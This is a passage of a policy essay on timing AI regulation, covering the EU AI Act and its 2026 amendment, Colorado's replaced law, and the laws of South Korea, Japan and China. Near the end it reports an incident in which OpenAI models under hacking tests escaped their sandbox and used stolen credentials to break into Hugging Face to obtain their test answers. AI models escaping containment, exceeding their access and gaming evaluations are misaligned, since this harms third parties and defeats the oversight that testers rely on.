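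Rinehart replies to fears of catastrophe by saying that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". Detecting a danger helps only if someone can still stop it. Developers will often be the first to see the warning signs, so detection may require a law that makes them report what they find.

Uncertainty about AI is a weaker reason to wait than it seems. In Pindyck's model, widening the range of possible harm from $10–30 to $0–40 a ton raises the advantage of waiting from $87 million to $506 million. The increase comes entirely from the chance that the problem turns out to be mild and the policy unnecessary. But Pindyck kept the average harm the same. When people discover a new way for AI to cause a disaster, they usually have to raise their estimate of the average harm too, which is a reason to act sooner.

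Waiting is also worthwhile only if the uncertainty shrinks, and it may not shrink while each generation of AI models replaces the last. The argument for waiting would then be just as strong every year, like Savigny's argument against a code.

Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, start from the same theory but conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, because the harm could be close to existential. They treat AI regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon, and recommend reopening decisions as evidence arrives. *Radical Optionality* takes a position between theirs and Rinehart's, proposing that governments build their capacity to regulate before imposing heavy rules.

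The finance argument is strongest against detailed technical requirements, such as a prescribed test for dangerous models, which may soon be out of date and are costly for firms to build around. It is much weaker against duties to keep records or report serious incidents. These cost comparatively little and provide information that a legislature might not get even after years of waiting.

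## Did the EU AI Act fix the assumptions of 2021 into law?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In between, ChatGPT popularized a kind of AI that the proposal had not provided for. Lawmakers added rules for it but kept most of the original structure. The act's rules for the products that firms sell therefore reflect a 2021 understanding of AI, while its rules for the underlying models reflect an understanding from 2023.

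### A law modelled on product safety

The Commission started from EU product-safety law, in which the rules for a product depend on what the manufacturer intends it for. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, the permeable fabrics that engineers use to reinforce or drain soil. A manufacturer follows one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams.

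The 2021 proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring. It put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and border control, put lighter transparency duties on some others, and left the rest, such as spam filters, alone. A system's category depended largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider described in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. For high-risk systems, the intended purpose also determined how the provider had to test the system, how accurate it had to be, and how long the provider had to keep its logs.

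This suited the AI that policymakers had been reading about. The Commission set out its approach in a February 2020 white paper, and one of the few concrete harms it described was racial bias in software that predicts reoffending. The best-known program of this kind, COMPAS, was mainly a statistical formula that turned a few facts about a defendant into a score. Boine and Rolnick argue that the Commission came to see AI as statistical software that had a narrow job and did harm mostly through bad data. In 2018 the Commission had defined AI as systems that act "with some degree of autonomy" to achieve goals. Its 2021 definition dropped autonomy and described software that produces outputs for objectives set by humans.

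That picture was already out of date when the Commission proposed the Act, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, ten months earlier, in June 2020. Boine and Rolnick attribute the oversight to path dependence, since the Commission had already chosen its approach in the white paper and kept to it.

### Models without a purpose

A general-purpose model can write children's stories, find bugs in code and rank job applicants. Researchers have used one to reproduce COMPAS scores. Under the 2021 text, a company selling a CV-ranking tool built on such a model would have had to meet the high-risk duties, but the company that trained the model would not, although it knew far more about how the model worked.

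Better wording would not have solved this. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening all help somebody make a decision about a person, so one set of duties on fairness and explanation can cover them all. Evaluators can also check the tools' predictions against known outcomes. The uses of a general-purpose model have much less in common, so a rule aimed at the model itself can refer to little except technical properties such as its size, which are often poor proxies for the harm. The paper recommends regulating uses and their effects instead. That is good advice for most harms, but works less well for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because it may be too late to prevent the harm once someone has used the model that way.

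*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and others warned the Commission in August 2021 that its proposal did not address general-purpose AI models. Risto Uuk works for the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, and helped to shape the act's rules on these models. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that general-purpose models might need separate treatment, and France developed the idea when it took over the chair in 2022.

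OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about a week before the Council finished its version of the act. That version already put some duties on providers of general-purpose systems. Parliament went further in June 2023 with tiered duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built.

The two institutions then had to agree. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that several member states, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged Parliament's approach that autumn, and that general-purpose AI was one of the most disputed subjects. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the text the following March by 523 votes to 46.

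The final act has a separate set of duties for models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to firms that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models have only the copyright and summary duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", whether open or closed, must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate misuse, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

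Lawmakers closed the gap by adding rules for models to the original rules for uses, which they left mostly unchanged. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, identifies a weakness in how the two sets of rules fit together. The act puts extensive duties on models with systemic risk, but the products through which most people use those models have only transparency duties unless their use is on the high-risk list.

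### The compute threshold

The act's main test for systemic risk is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to judge, especially before anyone has used the model, so the act presumes that a model meets the test if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion) to train it.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains the appeal of counting the operations used to train a model. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate the figure before training begins, and regulators can check it afterwards. Training a model large enough to be covered costs millions of dollars, so the rule spares universities and small companies. The article also warns that the count is an imprecise guide to danger, and recommends using it only to decide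 which models to examine, with some way of updating the threshold.

The act broadly follows that advice. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider whose model crosses the threshold must tell the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, within two weeks. The provider can then try to show that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, taking account of factors such as its autonomy and number of users.

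Carey is harsher and considers the threshold nearly meaningless because it does not identify the risk. One of Carey's examples is a model below the threshold that somebody builds into critical infrastructure. But critical infrastructure is on the act's high-risk list, so the older half of the law is meant to cover that case.

Improving training efficiency is a more serious problem. The same law journal article cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the training computation every nine months. If that rate has held since the December 2023 deal, there have been four doublings. A developer could then match a 2023 model that took 10^25 operations with about a sixteenth as many, and the act would not presume that the new model poses systemic risk.

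Developers can also get more out of a model by using more computation when it answers a question, to work through a long chain of reasoning or to make many attempts and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses enough computation when answering. The AI Act's threshold doesn't count this computation. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. The act partly accounts for this by counting the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, as well as for the main training run.

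Only a handful of models met the threshold in 2023. The research group Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, though it had to estimate many of the figures from test scores or what it knew about the developer's hardware. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

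The threshold is now too high to catch some efficient models and too low to single out the most advanced ones. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the act still presumes that it poses a systemic risk, although it is far behind the best models of 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The higher threshold would miss more of the efficient models, and it would shorten the list only for a while, since Epoch AI projects about 30 models above it by the start of 2027. No single threshold can fix both errors, because training computation is becoming a less reliable guide to capability.

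The threshold is fairly easy to change. The act instructs the Commission to amend it by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and also lets the Commission add other benchmarks and indicators. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and the Commission had not committed to one. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force. American officials readily used a similar power to raise their supercomputer limits. The Commission may have a reason to hold back, since companies plan large training runs well in advance and want to know which rules will apply.

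### How well does the act cover AI agents?

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions, such as browsing websites, running code or sending messages, with little supervision. The act covers the models behind the most capable agents fairly well, but the agents themselves only partly.

Agents do count as AI systems under the Act. The final definition mentions "varying levels of autonomy", a phrase from Parliament's 2023 text. That text restored the idea of autonomy, which the Commission had dropped in 2021. An agent built on a model with systemic risk also benefits from the model's evaluations, security measures and incident reports.

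The rules for systems fit agents less well, because they were written on the assumption that a system's purpose is set before anyone uses it. A general office agent gets a new purpose with each instruction. A manager might tell it to shortlist job applicants, which is on the high-risk list, even though the company that sold the agent never offered it for hiring. Under the act, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk counts as its provider. The manager's employer could then have to test and document a system that it did not build and cannot inspect.

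The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help in such cases by providing documentation and technical access. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and companies that sell general agents will probably put that in their terms. An agent that does damage outside the listed areas, for example by deleting a small firm's accounts, is not a high-risk system, no matter how autonomously it can act.

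The amendment also adds "Agentic AI", under "other emerging AI technologies", to a list of codes that testing bodies use to show what they are qualified to assess. A change in supervision will probably matter more. When the same company or group makes both a model and the product built on it, the AI Office now supervises both, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The officials who examine a model can therefore examine the agent as well. This narrows the gap Carey described, but neither change creates new duties for agents.

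### The 2026 amendment

The act also assumed that technical standards would be ready in time. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow for human oversight, but it says little about how. European standards bodies were to supply the detail.

The standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists where each standard stood on 10 July 2026, about three weeks before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Members had approved the standard on quality management, but it was not yet published. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still out for public comment, and those on bias and data quality would not go out until September. Even a finished standard does not help a firm prove compliance until the Commission has accepted it.

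The Commission proposed an amendment on 19 November 2025, and negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. The amendment became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites missing standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities, as reasons for the amendment.

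| Provision | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National schemes for testing AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
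| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |

Late standards were only one reason for the amendment. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for a pause on the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. *Governing rapid technological change* describes the Commission's proposal as deregulation in response to geopolitical competition. But the standards were missing, so the duties would have been hard to enforce on time even if nobody had wanted to loosen them.

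The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start within six or twelve months of its decision that the standards and other tools were available, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Parliament and the Council both rejected this and set fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but lawmakers are again assuming that the standards will be ready by then. The assumption is safer this time because most of the drafts exist. If it proves wrong, lawmakers will again have to choose between enforcing duties without standards and passing another delay.

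The delay will also let some systems avoid the duties for much longer than sixteen months. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the amendment makes clear that selling one unit is enough to exempt others of the same type and model. So a company could start selling a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements, with most of the harm falling on rejected applicants. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

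Lawmakers moved much faster on the new bans, which cover systems that produce realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it offers a system for that purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The Commission had not proposed the bans, but the Council and Parliament each added one to their positions in March 2026, and the bans took effect less than nine months later. They are the clearest example so far of lawmakers updating the act for a new use of the technology, as the recitals refer to the spread of "nudification" apps since the act was adopted.

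Several other changes corrected or loosened existing rules:

- Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a "safety component", because the old one risked making a product high-risk on account of harmless features.
- They softened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to support their learning.
- They moved AI in machinery largely out of the act and into the EU's machinery regulation.
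- They let more firms use sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias.

Lawmakers moved the dates, adjusted some duties and reorganized supervision, but left the basic assumptions about AI from 2021 and 2023 in place. They did not change the definition of an AI system or of its intended purpose, the list of high-risk uses, or the articles that classify general-purpose models and set their providers' duties, including the compute threshold.

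### Did the act adapt, or did haste spoil it?

Uuk rejects the story that ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise and exposed an obsolete law. The record supports Uuk on the chronology. Outsiders had pointed out the gap fifteen months before ChatGPT's release, and the Council was already working on it. Uuk also points to the code of practice for general-purpose models, which regulators can update without amending the law. Nearly a thousand people and organizations helped draft it, and more than twenty companies have signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

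But most of the adaptation that Uuk describes happened before the act was law. Negotiators can rewrite a bill freely because no firm has yet built anything around it, so their success does not show that the EU can correct a statute already in force. The 2026 amendment is better evidence, and it is mixed. Lawmakers responded quickly to sexual deepfakes and moved the high-risk dates with only days to spare. The Commission can update the compute threshold without a new statute, but it had still not done so.

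Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's main drafter, blames haste. In a September 2025 newspaper interview that Silicon Continent quotes, he said that ChatGPT created "enormous time pressure" and that everyone wanted to pass a law before the Commission's and Parliament's terms ended in spring 2024. On this account, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to a nearly finished bill when they should have started a separate, more careful process.

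Haste is a good explanation for the rules on models. The concept of systemic risk came into the act late in the drafting, and its compute threshold was out of date within about two years. A 36-hour session is a poor way to settle technical definitions. Carey adds that lawmakers left the details of systemic risk largely to the code of practice, whose drafters consulted the companies that make the models. One draft of the code moved risks to fundamental rights onto a list that providers only had to consider.

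But it does not explain the rest of the act. The Commission chose to base the law on intended purpose in 2020 and 2021, when there was no rush. Silicon Continent makes the same point about the high-risk list. Its example is software that works out what each pupil knows and adapts the lessons, which is high-risk because it evaluates learning. An American entrepreneur exaggerated in telling the essay's author that such a product would soon be illegal in Europe. High-risk systems are legal if they meet the requirements, and the ban in schools is on inferring pupils' emotions. But lawmakers wrote the category before anyone was building tutors on models like ChatGPT, and it is still in the act. The reliance on unfinished standards also dates from the original design.

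Mazzini and Uuk each have a stake in the answer. Mazzini drafted the 2021 text and blames what came later, while Uuk defends provisions that the Future of Life Institute lobbied for. Judging by the record, the older half of the act seems to have problems because it followed an inherited template, and the newer half because it was written in haste.

Mazzini's separate process would have had a drawback too, because it would have delayed the rules. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. If a new Commission had begun work on general-purpose models at the end of 2024 and moved at the same pace, its law would have entered into force in early 2028. Under the act, providers have had to document their models and report serious incidents since August 2025. Those duties depend very little on how the technology develops, so passing them early was probably justified.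 The case for waiting to set the 10^25 figure was much stronger.

*Governing rapid technological change* surveyed experts in mid-2024 and found broad agreement that future-proof regulation would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on scope or technical details. Only two of the 22 people in the first round came from industry, but the delay in standards supports the panel's view. The duties on hiring tools were reasonably clear, but no provider has yet had to meet them. Agents fit this view less well, because the AI Office cannot enforce high-risk duties against a system that the act does not classify as high-risk.

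## What happened to comprehensive AI laws in Colorado and East Asia?

While the EU postponed parts of its AI Act and kept the rest, Colorado replaced its AI law two years after passing it, before anyone had enforced it. South Korea and Japan passed broad laws that require less of companies, and China has put off a single AI law in favour of narrower rules.

### Colorado goes first

In 2024 Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of Colorado's Senate, and James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, sponsored matching AI bills that they hoped other states or Congress would copy. Colorado's bill was close to its final votes when Connecticut's governor threatened to veto Maroney's. Rodriguez went ahead, although Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted the bill to create a task force instead. The bill passed the Senate by 28 votes to 7 and the House by 41 to 22, according to The Sum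 & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

In a joint letter published by the lenders' association AFSA (2024), business groups complained that Colorado's bill had passed in less than four weeks and that key decisions about it had depended on Connecticut's bill. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that Colorado's bill contained too few safeguards.

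Polis signed the bill, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", objecting to its "complex compliance regime". Its duties would not start until February 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that Polis wanted industry and others to use the time to "fine tune" them. Less than a month later, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised to narrow the definition of AI, focus on developers instead of small firms that use their software, and return to investigating discrimination after it occurs.

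### Two years of failed repairs

Rodriguez introduced an amending bill, SB 25-318, a week before a Senate committee considered it on 5 May 2025. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), it would have removed the duty to take "reasonable care" against discrimination. It would also have delayed the most demanding duties until 2027 and exempted more small firms. The state's technology association still opposed the bill, so Rodriguez asked the committee to shelve it. A union lobbyist told the committee that industry had been offered 90 per cent of what it wanted but could not agree among itself, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

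That afternoon Polis, Weiser and several members of Congress asked the legislature for a delay until January 2027. A House member's proposal for a delay the next day set off 90 minutes of manoeuvring but also failed (The Sum & Substance, *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations*, 2025).

Polis put the law back on the agenda in August 2025, in a special session called mainly to fill a $750 million hole in the budget. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reports four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that negotiators reached a tentative deal on a Sunday, but it collapsed by Monday, mainly over how liable developers and their customers should be when AI discriminates. The legislature agreed only on a new start date, 30 June 2026.

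On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the act. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) opens by comparing AI with the printing press, and the case depends partly on whether the act violates developers' freedom of speech. The federal government moved to join the suit on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the constitution's guarantee of equal protection, both because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect racial groups or the sexes and because it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

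Weiser and xAI then jointly asked the court to pause enforcement, and it agreed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the order bars Weiser from enforcing the 2024 act, or any replacement passed that session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by a large majority, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Read literally, the new act leaves the old text in place until 1 January 2027, six months after the old duties were due to begin. This has had little practical effect, because only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 act and the court order stops him from doing so. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended.

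### What changed between the two acts

Both acts concern decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, health care and education. They distinguish developers, who make a system, from deployers, the firms that use it.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a "substantial factor" in such a decision | Software using personal data that "materially influences" such a decision |
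| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required of developers and deployers | Not required |
| Impact assessments | Yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial change | None |
| After a decision against someone | Main reasons, correction of data, and an appeal to a human if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Attorney general's rules | Optional | Required on explanations and human review, optional on the rest |
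| Liability for discrimination | Attorney general can also penalize a lack of care | Existing discrimination law, with fault divided between developer and deployer |

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or content. *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "AI system", so a court no longer has to decide whether a scoring program counts as one. The new law instead regulates "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and produces output used to make, or help make, decisions about individuals.

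PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes Colorado's 2026 AI act as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The act's definitions fit that description, but its duties do not. Under the 2024 act, a deployer had to check every year that its system was not discriminating, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if it found discrimination. The 2026 act mostly requires notices, documents and records, so a company can comply without finding out whether its system treats groups differently. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, but victims and regulators will have less information to prove it.

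The exclusions in the 2026 act are better drafted than those in the 2024 act. The 2024 act listed technologies, including calculators, databases and spreadsheets, that did not count as high-risk "unless" they were a substantial factor in an important decision. But that was already the test for high-risk AI, so the list excluded nothing. The 2026 act excludes most of these tools outright, along with fraud prevention. A bankers' group had complained that the wording of the 2025 amendment could have forced banks to notify customers about every blocked card payment.

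The acts also treat chatbots differently. The 2024 act covered a chatbot once it became a substantial factor in a decision, whatever its maker had intended. The 2026 act excludes chatbots that provide information to consumers if nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. An employer who ignores those terms and asks a chatbot to rank job applicants might argue that the act doesn't apply. An applicant could answer that the exclusion also requires that no "person" intended such a use, and that the employer did. Colorado has left this question to the attorney general's rules or the courts. The EU has a similar problem with general-purpose agents.

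The new act divides liability more precisely. A developer can be liable in a discrimination case only if the deployer used the system for a purpose the developer had intended, documented or sold it for. Contract terms that make one side pay for the other's discrimination are generally void, which protects small employers that have to accept a software company's terms.

The attorney general has to write many of the details by 1 January 2027, the day the duties start. The legislature provided $46,190 for this work and assumed it would take two-fifths of one full-time post. The department published revised draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. As in the EU, this timetable leaves companies little time between the final rules and the first duties. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the U.S. Chamber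 of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a gap of at least twelve months. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw notes that this offer would not bind it. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

### Why did Colorado replace its law?

The case that lawmakers misunderstood the technology is fairly weak. The definition of AI was too broad, and the useless list of exclusions suggests hasty drafting. But the legislature wrote the act more than a year after ChatGPT's release and explicitly addressed chatbots. The 2026 act also keeps the central idea that the law should apply to important decisions about people, in nearly the same areas. No firm ever had to comply with the original act, so nobody could learn from experience whether its assumptions about how AI works were wrong.

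The lawmakers' worst assumption was that other states would adopt a common framework. Connecticut's bill stalled, and the governors of California and Virginia vetoed similar bills. That left Colorado with duties that no other state imposed, which made complaints about cost more persuasive. Polis had warned about a patchwork of state laws when he signed the act.

Lobbying shaped what went into the replacement. Rodriguez told the Senate in August 2025 that large technology companies had rejected the compromise because they disliked the liability. This is a sponsor's account of the other side's motives, but it fits the 2026 act, which limits developers' liability and drops the duty of care. Technology companies were not the only opponents. A House member who supported the 2025 delay said that school districts and universities had also asked for changes, and the attorney general who would have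 enforced the act signed the letter asking for more time.

Compliance costs were a concern, especially for small firms using software they had not written, though the 2024 act excused many deployers with fewer than fifty employees from its heaviest paperwork. All the cost figures were forecasts, so two years of argument produced very little evidence of actual costs. Crenshaw complains that the state has not published an estimate of the cost of the new rules either.

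Colorado wanted to revise the act before federal pressure began. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised changes in June 2024, and an amendment that would have removed the duty of care failed in May 2025. President Trump's order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws came in December 2025 (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026). The lawsuit challenging the act may still explain why the legislature agreed on a revision in spring 2026 after failing three times. The replacement also dropped the definition of algorithmic discrimination, including its exception for diversity, which was one of the Justice Department's two targets.

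Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told CBS News (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026) that the 2024 act was "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time. He was probably ahead of the politics, because three of the four causes would have existed even if the drafters had described AI perfectly.

Colorado's 2024 act may have been useful because its approaching start date gave companies a reason to negotiate over notices, explanations and human review, which they might otherwise have resisted. But passing it did not get Colorado to enforceable rules sooner than Connecticut, which dropped its own 2024 bill. Mills reports that a later Connecticut AI law began to impose duties on 1 October 2026, three months before Colorado's could start. They include a duty on employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. The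 comparison is rough because the two laws cover different things.

### South Korea puts the details in a decree

South Korea's National Assembly merged nineteen bills into one AI Basic Act, which passed on 26 December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. The act both promotes and regulates the AI industry. It defines AI very broadly, as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and understanding language.

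The act puts duties on companies that provide "high-impact" AI in listed areas, such as energy, health care, hiring and lending, and lets the government add areas by presidential decree. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI and label realistic fake images, audio and video. Developers of systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation must identify and reduce risks.

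The act contains no figure for that computation. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. The cabinet can revise a decree without a vote in the National Assembly, so a wrong number is relatively easy to correct. Changing the definition of AI or the basic division of duties would require new legislation, because both are in the act itself.

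One gap in the act's structure would be hard to fix by decree. Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, objected that the "users" the act protects are largely the hospitals, banks and public bodies that buy AI systems, not the patients or loan applicants those systems assess. The act does define people affected by AI but gives them few enforceable rights, which reflects a mistaken assumption about where harm arises.

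The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a large AI company. For many breaches, the government must first order the company to correct the problem and can fine it only if it refuses. The science ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. As of December 2026, the duties are in force but the grace period has not ended.

### Japan asks for cooperation

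Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion act on 28 May 2025, and the act took full effect that September. It set up an AI headquarters consisting of the whole cabinet under the prime minister and required the government to adopt a basic plan, which the cabinet did in December 2025. Companies that develop or use AI have a legal duty to cooperate with government measures, but the act sets no penalty for those that refuse.

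The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and it can give companies guidance and advice. Most of its power over companies comes from older laws, such as those on copyright, privacy and defamation. The act contains no technical thresholds or list of risky uses, so new technology could make very little of it obsolete.

The drawback of this approach became apparent in January 2026, when people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Japanese government asked X, the social network that offers Grok, to improve its safeguards, but could not fine the company under the AI act. The EU banned such systems in its 2026 amendment. Japan may not need a ban if companies follow official requests, as Japanese companies often do, but foreign companies may be less willing.

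### China keeps its rules provisional

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. Instead, regulators have written separate measures for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. In October 2025 the legislature also added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which sets general aims for supporting the technology and supervising its risks.

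China's generative AI measures show how quickly a regulator can write and revise narrower rules. The internet regulator published a draft in April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate, which no developer of a large language model could do. The final text, published in July, required only effective steps to improve the data and exempted systems not offered to the public. The measures took effect in August, and the regulator titled them "interim" because it expected to replace them.

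Chinese scholars disagree about whether a single law should follow. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led a group that published a model law in 2023, and scholars including Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, published another draft in 2024. Supporters of a law argue that scattered measures overlap and leave gaps, and that regulators' own rules have too little legal force. A ministry can normally impose only warnings, public criticism and limited fines under rules it writes itself. A statute could also settle questions that no single ministry controls, such as who is liable when AI causes harm.

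Opponents reply that the technology and the industry are changing too fast, that existing laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity already cover much of the danger, and that heavy duties could put Chinese companies at a disadvantage to American ones. They would rather regulate particular uses first and write the general law once practice has settled. This is close to Schmidt's advice to start with special statutes in new areas. It also has the weakness of Savigny's test, unless its supporters specify how they would know when to write the general law.

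China can revise its measures easily partly because courts and opposition parties have little power to obstruct the regulators. Other countries could copy the narrow scope and provisional titles of the Chinese measures, but to revise its rules as quickly, a democracy would have to give up hearings and judicial review that also protect people from bad rules.

### What four cases can say about timing

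| Place | Broad AI law | Position in December 2026 | Who can change the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Passed 2024, replaced 2026 | Duties due to start on 1 January 2027, with enforcement suspended by a court | Attorney general, by rule |
| South Korea | Passed 2024 | In force, with no fines for at least the first year | Cabinet, by decree |
| Japan | Passed 2025 | In force, without penalties | Cabinet, through its plan and guidelines |
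| China | None | Separate measures in force | Regulators |

The three statutes suggest that a broad AI law survives more easily if it leaves the disputed details to the executive or requires little of companies. But survival is a poor measure of success. Japan's act is unlikely to provoke a repeal campaign because it costs little to comply with, whether or not it protects anyone.

Colorado's experience is better evidence about how hard it is to amend an AI law. A long delay before the duties began let the legislature change course before firms had built much around the act. Even so, the change took two years and three failed attempts, because the people who had to agree on it disagreed about who should pay for discrimination. Delaying a law's start makes it easier to correct, but the delay helps less when the dispute is about money and responsibility than when it is about a technical fact.

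None of the four cases shows how much harm an early law prevents. Colorado has not enforced the duties in its law, South Korea has not begun to fine anyone, and Japan cannot fine anyone under its act. The cases also differ in more than timing. Colorado is a state under pressure from the federal government, while the other three are national governments with AI industries to promote. All three statutes date from after ChatGPT, so they cannot show what happens to a law written before a major change in the technology, as the EU's original proposal was.

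Better evidence could start to appear in 2027. Colorado's duties are scheduled to begin on 1 January, if the court allows the attorney general to enforce them, and South Korea's grace period could end three weeks later. Researchers could then compare what companies in the two places disclose about hiring and lending systems. They will have less information than the 2024 Colorado act would have provided, because the legislature removed the requirement for yearly impact assessments.

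## What can govern AI while a comprehensive statute waits?

AI is still governed while a legislature puts off a comprehensive statute. Some lawyers think the courts and the general law can handle most problems. Others want narrow laws that require developers to disclose what they know, so that later rules rest on better evidence. A third group wants binding limits on the most powerful systems now, because some harm cannot be undone.

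An incident in July 2026 tested all of these positions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. It ran the models in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet except for one internal service that fetched software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might store the answers to their test, and broke in with stolen credentials.

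Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days and got into five customer datasets.

### The case for relying on the courts

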